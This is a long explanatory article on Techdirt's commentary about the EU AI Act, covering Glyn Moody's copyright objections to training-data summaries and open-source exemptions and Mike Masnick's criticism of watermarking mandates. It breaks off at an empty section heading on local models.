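# Techdirt's Commentary on the EU AI Act and European AI Regulation

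## What has Techdirt published about the EU AI Act, and who wrote it?

Techdirt is an American technology policy blog that Mike Masnick founded in 1997 and still edits. It usually covers copyright, online speech, surveillance and government regulation of internet companies. Only a handful of its posts deal with the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of these are by the contributor Glyn Moody, who approaches the Act through copyright. Masnick's main criticism, from August 2026, concerns the duty to mark AI-generated content.

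Masnick also founded the Copia Institute, a think tank that works alongside Techdirt and files briefs and comments on internet law. Moody is a technology journalist who wrote *Rebel Code*, a history of free software. In a later book, *Walled Culture*, he argues that traditional copyright law and the online world are growing incompatible. Techdirt often republishes posts from his blog of the same name, and that origin explains much of his choice of which parts of the Act to discuss.

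### The law in outline

*An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) describes a law that takes its structure from European product safety, where a manufacturer has to show that a toy or a lift meets certain requirements before selling it. American readers tend to expect a law about rights or about particular companies. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. It allows high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers, but their makers must manage risks, keep documentation and provide for human oversight. Some other systems carry only disclosure duties, and most carry almost no duties.

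The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, after preparatory work that Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, traces to 2020. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the Act was still a draft. The European Parliament's negotiating position, adopted in June 2023, added duties for the makers of large general models, including a duty to disclose copyrighted training material. Parliament and the member states' governments reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The original schedule, which Osborne (2025) gives in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, phased the rules in until August 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that Parliament adopted in June 2026, has since changed that schedule, though Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks it mostly gave the EU more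 time.

The Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and go into many products, has applied since August 2025. Providers must draw up technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork. The Act presumes that the most powerful models, those whose training takes more than 10^25 computing operations, pose "systemic risk", and their providers must also test them, report serious incidents and protect them against theft.

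Article 50 is a separate set of transparency rules, in which the law firm Greenberg Traurig counts four obligations. Providers must let people know when they are dealing with an AI system and must mark synthetic content so machines can recognise it. Organisations that use AI must tell people about emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, and must label deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest.

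### Moody's posts, 2023 to 2026

Moody's first known Techdirt post on the Act, *EU Parliament Fails To Understand That The Right To Read*, dates from October 2023, when the law was still a draft. He argued that Parliament's disclosure rule for training data was unworkable and predicted that it would drive AI companies elsewhere.

Moody returned to the subject in 2024, after the Act's adoption, in the Techdirt article *French Collection Society Wants A Tax On Generative AI*. SPEDIDAM, the French society that collects royalties for performers and passes them on, wanted AI suppliers to pay for output that involves no protectable human creativity. The payment would be modeled on the private-copying levy, which compensates artists for home copying. Moody wrote that supporters of such a scheme were now citing the AI Act as another reason for it.

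Much of Moody's case against the levy is about the record of the societies that would collect it. A Slovak society sought money from villages when their children sang, once on Mother's Day. A Belgian one wanted a licence fee from lorry drivers who listened to the radio alone in their cabs. These examples show how far such bodies will stretch a claim, but they show little about how a new levy would share out its proceeds. On that point, Moody relies on a report, quoted in his book, about corruption and mismanagement in the sector. His economic objection bears more directly on Europe. He argues that wealthy American companies could absorb the charge more easily than European ones. That seems plausible for a flat charge but less so for one that rises with revenue, and Moody does not discuss the rate. The Act itself contains no levy, so the post is about the lobbying that followed it.

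Moody has also written favorably about the Act. In Techdirt's *Public AI, Built On Open Source, Is The Way Forward*, he welcomes its lighter treatment of open-source systems, which he sees as an opening for non-commercial European AI. The post probably dates from 2025 or 2026, since Moody describes *Rebel Code*, a book published in 2001, as a quarter of a century old.

Techdirt published two more posts by Moody in July 2026. The first, on 1 July, covered a temporary injunction from the Regional Court of Munich. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements, unlike ordinary search results, which only point to other people's pages, and held the company directly liable. The ruling is European law on AI in the broad sense, but the dispute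 was about liability for false claims. *How The Spread Of Local AI Models Makes Copyright Enforcement Harder*, published on 14 July, deals mainly with the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive. It mentions the AI Act as a recent law that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are already outpacing.

### Masnick on marking AI-generated content

Techdirt published Masnick's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) on 20 August, in response to a change at Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had signed the EU's code of practice on marking and begun to watermark everything Claude produces, as Stanciuc (2026) reported on 12 August in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*. Some users were angry. Masnick wrote that they were right to be upset, but for the wrong reasons and at the wrong target.

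A text watermark of this kind is a statistical bias in word choice. A language model picks each next word, or piece of a word, partly at random from several likely candidates. The company uses a secret key to bias that choice slightly, and anyone with the key can later check a text for the same bias. Suppose, to simplify, that the key favours half of the vocabulary at each step. Ordinary prose will use a favoured word about half the time. If marked prose does so 60 per cent of the time, a 1,000-word passage will be more than six standard deviations from chance, which is close to proof. Over 25 words, the same bias amounts to one standard deviation, which is too little to support any conclusion. The signal is weaker in heavily edited text and in computer code, which has fewer interchangeable ways to write the same thing.

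Masnick has no sympathy for people who fear they can no longer cheat, and little for the complaint that the tilt worsens the choice of words. He worries that a watermark reduces every kind of AI use to a yes or a no. He uses AI tools to review and edit his articles but not to write them, and a label can't show the difference. He expects people who dislike all AI use to treat the mark as an accusation, and the harm to fall on those with good reasons to use the tools, including non-native English speakers and some disabled people.

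Masnick's objection is better than the familiar one that AI detectors make mistakes. It holds even if the detector is always right, because what the detector finds is not misconduct. But it depends on outsiders being able to run the check, which requires the key.

It is less clear how much of the blame belongs to the Act. Masnick concedes that the code of practice does not require a mark on text that a model has only cleaned up, translated or spellchecked, and that Anthropic marks it anyway. The exemption is partly in the Act itself, since Article 50(2) exempts tools that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input. Masnick allows that separating such text from other output would be awkward for the company, and that lightly processed text is less likely to show the mark. So some of the harm he describes comes from how Anthropic chose to comply. He also doubts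 the company's explanation for applying the watermark outside Europe.

His account of the Act's history is less reliable. He writes that the EU rushed out the Act as language-model tools were becoming popular, but the Commission proposed it nineteen months before ChatGPT's release, and the proposal already contained a duty to disclose deepfakes. Negotiators later added the duty on providers to mark content at the source, so his claim fits that provision better than the law as a whole.

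Masnick's argument also relies on the premise that deepfakes have not become much of a problem. He supports it with a prediction that Techdirt made in 2019 and with research on the "liar's dividend", the advantage that a person caught on a genuine recording gains by calling it fake, but he gives no count of harmful fakes. The threat he plays down is mostly fake video and sound, while the injuries he fears come from marks on text. Someone could accept everything he writes about text and still want marks on video. His evidence probably supports, at most, a narrower Article 50.

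A week later, in Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026), Masnick turned to images and video, and to privacy. He drew on a report by WITNESS, a human rights group that generally supports AI transparency rules and helped work on the EU's code. The report examines C2PA, an industry standard for attaching a signed record of origin to a file. In its central scenario, a documentary filmmaker who uses no AI installs editing software that supports the standard, because her distributors require it, and enters her name and email address during setup. By default, the software adds those details to every file she exports. When she later films a confrontation between managers and workers and tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation abroad, the file includes her name.

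WITNESS fears that governments will build on this system. A state could require journalists to register before their work can carry verified credentials, and the C2PA standard would need no technical change to allow it. A well-meaning regulator could cause similar harm by mandating C2PA without understanding what it enables. Masnick adds that laws requiring proof of age or identity are already spreading, and he thinks this makes an identity requirement for publishing almost inevitable once marking is compulsory.

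"Close to inevitable" is a stronger claim than the scenario supports. The AI Act requires a mark showing that content is artificial, but does not require the mark to identify who made it. In the story, distributors insist on the software, and a badly chosen default leaks the name. The Act contributes indirectly by giving companies a legal reason to adopt a standard with poor privacy settings. Masnick concludes only that watermarking's designers and regulators should deal with the risk, not that watermarking should stop, and that more modest conclusion is well supported.

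### Gaps in the coverage, and disagreements among the writers

Techdirt's tags make its coverage of the Act look even thinner than it is. In May 2026 the tag "ai act" held only Moody's 2023 post. By July, a month before the watermark posts, it also listed Masnick, so at least one earlier piece by him must touch on the Act. A second tag, "eu ai act", lists Masnick and Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*. Neither tag includes everyone who has written about the law.

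Still, the posts described above concern a small part of the Act: the training-data summary, the relief for open-source models and the marking of synthetic content. None is about the high-risk tier (the bulk of the Act), the banned practices or the safety duties for the most powerful models. Techdirt does publish on some of the same technologies in other settings. A guest article by Anne Toomey McKenna, a privacy lawyer affiliated with Penn State, describes facial recognition cameras in the stadiums of the 2026 World Cup and warns that surveillance systems rarely go away once they are in place. McKenna focuses on the weakness of American law and does not discuss the European ban.

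These posts don't establish a shared editorial position at Techdirt. On 22 July 2026, the blog published *The Corrupt, Xenophobic Hysteria Behind The 'TikTok Ban'*, which attacks the idea of banning Chinese AI models from the United States. Masnick, writing on Techdirt a week later, credited it to "Karl", almost certainly Karl Bode, a regular contributor who made a similar argument about Chinese cars there in September. The July post recommends letting the Chinese models compete while "well-staffed regulators" protect privacy, national security, labour and consumer rights, and it criticises the US for failing to pass even a basic privacy law for the internet era. Techdirt's *Trump's Bumbling, Racist Anti-China Protectionism Extends To Data Centers*, from August, repeats the recommendation and adds environmental regulators.

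That is a call for more regulation than America has, but it does not endorse the EU's version, which the July post never mentions. In the same month Techdirt also published Keith Fentonmiller, a former attorney at the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. The commission had proposed that developers who steer a chatbot toward aims its users do not expect are likely engaging in false advertising. Fentonmiller objected that such steering is editing, which the US Constitution protects, and that a disclosure label would not reliably protect a developer from legal trouble. Masnick is also wary of labels, but for practical reasons that would apply equally in a country without the First Amendment.

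## Why did Glyn Moody object to the summary of training data?

Moody argued that the summary of training data the European Parliament wanted from AI developers was both impossible to write and unnecessary. He was largely right that it was impossible, at least if the wording proposed at the time meant a full list of works. His claim that it was unnecessary was weaker, because it assumes that authors can keep their work out of a model without knowing what its developer has taken.

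Parliament's amendment to the draft AI Act would have made developers disclose a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. In an October 2023 Techdirt post, Moody objected that there is an enormous amount of this material, and that it is often unclear whether an item is under copyright at all, so developers could not tell what belonged in the summary. He also argued that the Copyright Directive already lets developers copy and analyse publicly available material unless the rightsholder objects, so the new duty would cost a lot and give rightsholders nothing they lacked. He concluded that Parliament had "sabotaged its own AI Act", and expected AI companies to set up elsewhere.

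Much of this comes from another blog, DisCo, which Moody quotes at length. DisCo warned of having to summarise "half the internet" and supplied the account of existing copyright law. DisCo, short for Disruptive Competition Project, belongs to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade association funded by dues from technology companies, including Google, Meta and Amazon. Moody doesn't mention the connection. It would have been useful to his readers because some of the companies behind the blog would have had to write the summaries, though that doesn't make DisCo wrong.

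### Reading, mining and training

Moody's practical complaints rest on a principle he puts as "the right to read is the right to train". He adapted it from a column he wrote about five years earlier, when the EU was negotiating the Copyright Directive. In that column, he wrote that the right to read is the right to mine, a slogan open-access campaigners had used since about 2012.

Text and data mining means running software over a large amount of material to find patterns, such as searching thousands of medical papers for reports of the same side effect. A university that subscribes to a journal has paid for its staff to read every article. Moody accuses the copyright industry of insisting on a second payment before a computer could go through the same articles, which he calls a "double dip". The complaint seems fair for subscriptions.

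It fits AI training less well. Developers gathered much of their text from the open web without paying anyone, and some of it from pirated books. A novelist whose book reached a training set through a pirate site wasn't paid for that copy, so she can't be asking to be paid twice.

The comparison with reading is also imperfect, because copyright controls copying and a developer has to copy a work to train on it. That is why European law needs an exception for text and data mining. Some of Moody's readers also objected that scale matters. One pointed out that no human memorises tens of thousands of books, and recalled getting ChatGPT to reproduce the opening pages of *The Hobbit* with only a few words changed. Moody could answer that search engines also copy the web on a vast scale, and that any harm to authors comes from what a model produces. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes the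 right to train depend on what the model does afterwards, a condition nobody attaches to reading.

The principle that a right to read includes a right to train also conflicts with the rest of the post. It implies that rightsholders should have no opt-out at all, yet Moody cites the opt-out as the reason they need no further protection. He can hold both views on the grounds that rightsholders already have more than they deserve. Readers who don't share the principle will first want to know whether the opt-out works.

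### What an opt-out needs

The Copyright Directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research, and rightsholders cannot opt out. Article 4 lets everyone else mine works, including for commercial purposes, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved them. For works on the internet, the reservation must be machine-readable, such as in a website's metadata. Both exceptions require lawful access, so a pirated copy should fall outside them whether or not its author opted out.

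João Quintais, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, set out these rules in the spring of 2023 in Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act*. He saw a clear shortcoming in Article 4, because people need a way to find out whether a developer has used their work or is about to. His example of an opt-out in practice is Have I Been Trained, a website where artists could withdraw their pictures from the training data for an upcoming version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The company behind the site counted more than a billion withdrawals by late April 2023. People could search the data only because LAION, the German non-profit that compiled it, had made it public.

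A publisher can opt out blindly by telling every crawler (the software that collects web pages) to stay off its site, but this does nothing about copies on other people's sites or pages that a developer collected earlier. The publisher also can't easily tell whether the developer obeyed. One of Moody's commenters raised this sort of problem, asking how a French author would use the power to refuse after learning that a pirated copy of their book was in Books3, a dataset used for AI training. Moody's post doesn't answer that question.

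Disclosure also comes too late to keep a work out of a model, because the developer publishes the summary when it releases the model. The summary can still give someone who had already opted out grounds for a complaint, and it can warn everyone else before the next round of training. Rightsholders hoped for more, but these uses are still more than the "nothing" in Moody's argument.

Other critics think opt-outs will fail authors even if everybody obeys them. Quintais cites Katharine Trendacosta and Cory Doctorow, who argue that a few dominant companies will make artists sign away their training rights as a condition of being published. Paul Keller, a copyright policy expert, by contrast expects opt-outs to give rightsholders more bargaining power when they negotiate licences. Disclosing training data would not by itself lead to either outcome.

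### From Parliament's wording to Article 53

Quintais gives Moody better support than DisCo does on whether anyone could comply. He was writing about a leaked draft that called for "a summary of the use of training data protected under copyright law", and he argued that compliance was impossible if this meant listing all or most of the works and their owners. Copyright requires so little originality that it covers an enormous range of ordinary writing and pictures. It arises without registration, so no complete register exists to check against. Ownership varies from one country to another and is poorly recorded. The text that Parliament adopted in June 2023 kept the draft's phrase and added that the summary must be "sufficiently detailed".

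But Quintais wanted lawmakers to work out what kind of transparency would make opt-outs usable, and suggested a duty of good faith or best efforts. Moody saw nothing in the amendment worth fixing. He equated it with a French proposal to list every author, although Parliament had asked for a summary.

The negotiators fixed the requirement. Article 53(1)(d) of the Act as adopted requires a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", and the duty itself no longer mentions copyright. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) confirms that the summary covers all data, whether or not anyone owns rights in it. This resolves Moody's second objection, because a developer no longer has to decide whether a forum post or a holiday photograph is original enough for copyright. Recital 107, part of the Act's explanatory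 preamble, addresses his first objection by calling for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". Developers can name their main datasets and describe the rest in prose.

Article 53(1)(c) requires every provider to adopt a copyright policy that covers detecting and respecting opt-outs. This is relevant to Moody's claim that the existing law was enough, because the Copyright Directive gave rightsholders the opt-out but the AI Act added a regulator to enforce it.

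The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary compliance guide from July 2025, has a chapter on how to meet the copyright duty. According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), companies that sign it commit to using crawlers that respect robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website crawlers may not visit. They must also honour other suitable machine-readable signals, which the Commission is still trying to get the two sides to agree on. Rightsholders disliked the draft chapter, and Fortune (2025) quoted major copyright holders as saying that the third draft "sets the bar so low as to provide no meaningful assistance". xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the part of the code on security, not the copyright chapter. It is still bound by the Act, because the AI Office, the Commission department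 that supervises these models, enforces Article 53 against all providers.

### The template, and a crawl of two million domains

The Commission published the template for the summary on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began to apply. How much a provider has to reveal depends on where the data came from. For material licensed commercially from rightsholders, it need only say that such licences exist and whether they cover text, images or something else. It must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data of its kind in the training set. It reports the total amount of text by ticking one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The think tank Open Future, which had proposed exact figures, criticises ranges this broad in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*.

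The rule on websites is the closest to Moody's "half the internet". A provider that crawls the web, or has someone do it on its behalf, must list the top 10 per cent of the domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. A small or medium-sized company must list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

A large provider that crawls two million domains has to list 200,000 of them. A small provider with the same crawl lists 1,000, or one domain in every 2,000, because it has to list either 5 per cent of its domains or 1,000, whichever is lower. The cap reduces the number only for crawls of more than 20,000 domains, so a small company that scraped 4,000 would list the full 5 per cent, or 200.

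These figures assume that the percentage applies to every domain in the crawl. The template mentions domains whose content went into training, and a developer may discard much of what it collects. If filtering removed half of the two million domains, a large provider might argue that it needs to list only 100,000. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported early uncertainty about the scope of this rule.

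A developer should be able to generate the list of 200,000 domains automatically from its crawler's records, without deciding who owns what, so the burden is far lighter than the one Moody described. The benefit has shrunk too, because ranking by size favours big sites, and a novelist's personal website or a local newspaper is very likely to be among the 1.8 million domains left out. If the list names a large blogging platform, its bloggers still don't learn whether the developer took their posts. A developer can also avoid listing domains for much of its data by using Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. The archive counts as a public dataset, so the developer names it instead of the domains.

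The Commission recommends but does not require that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a particular domain that isn't on the list. The summary is mandatory, and the fine for failing to provide a proper one can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office will not check whether particular works went into a model.

### What providers have published

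For the first year, the AI Office had no power to enforce the duty to publish summaries, and the largest developers did little to comply. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found in December 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models with only brief descriptions of the training data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported a January 2026 search that found four summaries, plus a Microsoft document that resembled one. The four came from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and Bria AI, none of which is a leading lab.

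Blankvoort and colleagues scored each document on up to 242 points, for transparency and for usefulness to someone trying to exercise their rights. The Swiss summary, for the Apertus models, scored 93 per cent for transparency and 97 per cent for usefulness, while Microsoft's scored 33 and 25 per cent. Microsoft answered the template's question about public data by saying that it follows the laws on personal information.

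Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and more summaries appeared. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, had counted 39 by 7 August in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled, so the 200,000-domain list was still hypothetical a year after the duty took effect. Most providers said they had used Common Crawl but not which edition, so nobody could look up which pages they had taken. Some summaries were so hard to find that the researchers came across them by accident.

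The AI Accountability Lab's running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to cover 80 summaries, and it lists another 46 models that appear to need one but have none. The best grades go to small European developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ for transparency and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gets a C, and both get a D+ for usefulness. A low grade does not prove a breach of the law, because the scoring method also counts fields that the template makes optional.

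This counts against Moody's claim that the rule was infeasible. If developers lacked the means to comply, the smallest should have struggled most, but some of them have done it best. Part of the gap has innocent explanations. Bria trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires little, and a project that already publishes its data would reveal little more by summarizing it. The large labs have to consider trade secrets and lawsuits. But these are reasons developers might not want to disclose their data, while Moody argued that they were unable to.

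The results are not a success for supporters of the rule either. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), by Stanford researchers including Rishi Bommasani and Daniel Ho, compares such rules to nutrition labels. It finds that they often miss their aims because policymakers pay too little attention to research on what makes disclosure effective. A C-grade summary that names Common Crawl but no websites is a good example.

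The AI Office made its first formal requests to companies for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests included questions about respect for copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

### Parliament asks for the list again

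By then the European Parliament had returned to an idea very like the one Moody attacked. On 10 March 2026 it adopted the resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. The resolution describes current opt-outs as often impractical and says that transparency "must consist of an itemised list" of every protected work used in training. This time the wording is plain, and Quintais's objections apply to it in full. The resolution also notes that copyright arises without registration, which is one reason nobody can compile such a list.

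The European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) makes the demand for a list in its preamble. The operative part is milder on this point and asks the Commission to keep improving the template. It also proposes that the EU's intellectual property office manage a central register of opt-outs, and that EU copyright law apply to any model sold in Europe, wherever it was trained. Its boldest request is for a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that a provider that has not been fully transparent used the claimant's work, unless the provider proves otherwise.

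If full transparency means the itemised list, every provider will fail the test and the presumption will apply to all of them. That may be less drastic than it sounds, because a company that cannot list every protected work in its data can often search the data for one particular book, which is all it would need to answer a claim. Checking a single title on request avoids most of the difficulties that Moody and Quintais raised, and would probably be more useful to an author than a list of 200,000 domain names.

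None of this is law, and the resolution doesn't oblige the Commission to propose anything, as COMMUNIA's *Parliament adopts INI report on AI and copyright* points out. COMMUNIA, which campaigns for the public domain, calls the text incoherent but welcomes Parliament's acceptance that the mining exceptions cover AI training. It objects to the demand that press publishers have "full control" over such uses, which could take news out of the exceptions altogether. The composers' and songwriters' alliance ECSA (2026), however, urged the Commission to act on the recommendations.

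The European Commission has promised neither the list nor the presumption. In its reply to Parliament, it restated the domain thresholds and said it would explore other ways for rightsholders to get the information they need. It is reviewing the Copyright Directive and finishing a study of an opt-out register that would recognise works by digital fingerprint, so that an opt-out could still apply to copies on other websites. A case before the EU's Court of Justice, Like Company v Google Ireland, should also clarify Article 4. According to Digital Policy Alert, the court's Advocate General said in a non-binding opinion of 3 November 2026 that chatbots may infringe press publishers' rights when they reuse articles in real time.

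## How does Techdirt judge the Act's treatment of open-source models?

Glyn Moody mostly approves of the Act's treatment of open-source models. In a Techdirt post on public AI, published some time after October 2025, he argues that the AI Act and the Copyright Directive together give non-commercial open-source models a legal advantage in Europe. His reading of the two laws is partly right, but he is too optimistic about how European developers work, because several of them don't trust the copyright exception on which the advantage depends.

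### The case for public AI

Moody says the AI Act excuses developers of open-source systems from paperwork that other developers have to produce, which he thinks could be a major incentive for Europeans to publish their models. He takes the other half of his argument from Paul Keller, who uses "public AI" to mean systems that organisations build in the public interest, to create public value.

Keller's *Article 3* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2025) is about universities, libraries and similar bodies, which can mine works for research under Article 3 of the Copyright Directive even if rightsholders opt out. Keller divides the making of a model into collecting data, preparing it and training on it. Each step only copies or extracts material, he says, so Article 3 covers all three. It doesn't cover publishing the dataset, which needs the rightsholders' permission, or releasing the finished model.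 But Keller thinks a release needs no permission as long as the model doesn't contain any of the works. A university could therefore train a model on its library's collection and release it without asking publishers, provided it doesn't sell the model itself.

Keller cites a legal opinion that Malte Stieper wrote for the German Library Association. It concludes that German libraries may assemble texts from their collections to train a language model for non-commercial research, and that a contract cannot take this right away. If so, publishers couldn't use subscription terms to forbid mining, which would end the "double dip" Moody complained about in 2023. But Stieper's example is a model for analysing the library's own collection, which is narrower than a general model for the public.

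Moody argues that Europe will never match the venture capital behind American start-ups or the Chinese government's long-term support for its own companies, so it should compete "by not competing" and build something different. He also hopes that public models might be acceptable to people who worry about how AI is made and used.

Moody writes that open-source licensing is "critical" to using Article 3, while Keller offers it only as an example of a release that fits a public-interest mission. Moody also leaves out Keller's views on paying creators. In Open Future's *Leveraging Article 3 of the CDSM Directive to build public AI models* (2025), a later version of the post, Keller suggests a levy or tax on commercial AI services, with some of the money going to creators. Moody attacked a French levy proposal in 2024, so he probably disagrees with Keller about the levy, though they agree about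 research.

### What the exemption covers

The exemption for open models is narrower than Moody's post suggests. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, Article 53(2) exempts them from keeping technical documentation for regulators and from giving information to companies that build on the model. Open models still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary. The duty that Moody called sabotage in 2023 therefore also applies to the projects he now recommends, though his post doesn't mention this.

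The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain why. A developer can publish a model's weights without revealing much about the training data or how it respected copyright. That seems right, and small open developers have coped with the requirement to summarize training data, and have published some of the best summaries.

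The copyright policy has to cover respect for opt-outs, and the guidelines repeat this for open models. But a research body working under Article 3 doesn't have to honour opt-outs. The sensible reading is that the AI Act makes developers obey whichever copyright rule applies to them, and doesn't remove a right they have under another law. The guidelines' chapter on open models doesn't state this, so a cautious university lawyer could conclude that research bodies must honour opt-outs too.

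To qualify for the exemption, a developer also has to publish information about the model. The European Commission expects this to cover the model's architecture, capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into a product. Much of this is the same information that the exemption excuses the developer from documenting for other companies.

The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token of text. A model with 30 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10^24 operations and keep the exemption, while one with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^25 and lose it. Osborne cites the research group Epoch AI, which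 counted 25 models above the threshold in February 2025, including Mistral Large 2, from France. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. The exemption therefore suits Europe if it takes Moody's advice and doesn't compete to build the largest models, but public AI models would lose it if they caught up with the largest.

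The exemption depends on the model's licence and on whether the developer charges for access, not on who made the model, so it doesn't follow Moody's contrast between public AI and "commercial systems". A Chinese or American company can meet the conditions as easily as a Polish university. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that the Commission's guidelines are not binding, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The guidelines require a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, including for business. Research-only licences don't qualify, nor do licences that require companies with many users to get separate permission. The developer may still sell optional support or a premium version.

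A public project can also miss them. Keller names GPT-NL, a model from the Dutch research organisation TNO, as a public effort. Drabczyk and Tarkowski (2026), in *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union*, report that TNO licenses the model free for research but charges businesses, which the Commission counts as monetisation. TNO needs the fees for further development, and it assumes that Dutch competition law would stop it from putting a publicly funded model on the market for free. Selling the model would also break Keller's condition for the Article 3 exception, but TNO doesn't need that exception because it trained only on licensed and public-domain text.

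Some small projects may avoid the duties in another way. GAMS is a family of Slovenian models built by taking an existing model trained mostly on English and training it further on Slovene. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If the original was trained on 9 trillion tokens, the Slovenian team would have to add more than 3 trillion to cross that threshold, which is far more Slovene text than exists. OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium, has to machine-translate text to get an additional 100 billion words for each of the smaller languages. Moody doesn't discuss the one-third rule, which probably helps such projects more than the open-source exemption does.

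### Developers who don't trust Article 3

Moody writes that public AI systems "avoid most of the legal problems" of training on copyrighted works. Drabczyk and Tarkowski's study, which COMMUNIA commissioned and published in June 2026, is the best available check on this claim. They held eight long interviews with engineers, lead researchers and specialists in law or data at six AI projects and a repository of climate publications. They chose the projects for relevance, so the results can't show how common a problem is across Europe. They also wanted to give policymakers arguments for defending Article 3. Tarkowski works at Open Future, which Keller co-founded, according to Bot Populi's *Paul Keller*.

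The interviewees called unclear text and data mining rules their biggest legal challenge. PLLUM, a Polish project run by public research institutions, could have relied on Article 3 but chose Article 4, with its opt-outs, so that businesses could use the model. SOOFI, a German consortium, began under Article 3 and switched to Article 4 for much the same reason. University legal teams often advise against Article 3 for such projects, according to COMMUNIA's *New study*.

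The rules on commercial use complicate Moody's idea that the AI Act and the Copyright Directive work together. The AI Act's exemption requires a licence that permits commercial use, and so does the EU funding behind OpenEuroLLM. But that permission makes lawyers doubt whether a project still counts as scientific research. A university could feel safer under Article 3 of the Copyright Directive by banning commercial use, but it would then lose the AI Act's exemption.

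Keller argues that only commercialisation by the developer matters, whatever other people do with the model later. He may well be right, but the developers regard the right to train as legally untested. The European Copyright Society (2025) is also more guarded, accepting that the exceptions can cover some training operations but certainly not every stage in the life of a model.

Keller's other condition, that the model contains none of the works, may be harder to meet. One consortium assumes that nobody can yet say definitively whether models memorise their training data. A reader of Moody's 2023 post got ChatGPT to reproduce the opening of *The Hobbit*, which is some evidence that they do.

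Developers who fall back on Article 4 have to deal with opt-outs in many forms, and one interviewee said that filtering out the ones in ordinary prose would use a significant part of the project's computing budget. Article 4 also stops developers from keeping the data once the mining ends. Under either article, it is unclear whether they may share the data. The HPLT project, for example, spent €6 million turning web data into 50 terabytes of clean text in 200 languages, but it may not be allowed to share that text with other researchers.

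The study probably overstates the retreat from Article 3, though. Drabczyk and Tarkowski write that all but one of the projects using the exceptions chose Article 4. Yet they describe OpenEuroLLM, GAMS and the climate repository as relying on Article 3, and only PLLUM and SOOFI as relying on Article 4. The confusion may arise partly because OpenEuroLLM and the repository respect opt-outs anyway. The repository does so to protect its reputation, and in case someone later decides that it doesn't qualify for the Article 3 exception.

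On these descriptions, only GAMS comes close to using the Article 3 exception as Keller and Moody recommend. Even so, its team had to negotiate for two years before Slovenia's National Library agreed, in June 2026, to provide its digitised in-copyright works.

Moody's "most" is too strong. The law may well give research bodies the advantage he describes, but few of these projects have been willing to rely on it fully. The Kluwer Copyright Blog post he quotes already says that many public institutions are unsure about Article 3 and hesitate to act.

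It is also unclear how good the resulting models would be. Moody points to Linux, the free operating system that runs nearly all of the world's top supercomputers. Stasenko (2026), in *The Commons we have not (yet) created*, doubts that AI can follow the same path and argues that open-source AI doesn't exist in the way open-source software does. Stasenko runs Pleias, which took part in the COMMUNIA study, trains only on openly licensed text, and wants to show that a fully open model is viable, even if it is less capable than proprietary ones. One interviewee called OpenEuroLLM "basically doomed for a long time" for lack of national-language data. Both OpenEuroLLM and SOOFI also use the Nemotron datasets from Nvidia, the American chipmaker, so public AI is a little less "uniquely European" than Moody suggests.

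### Models on private machines

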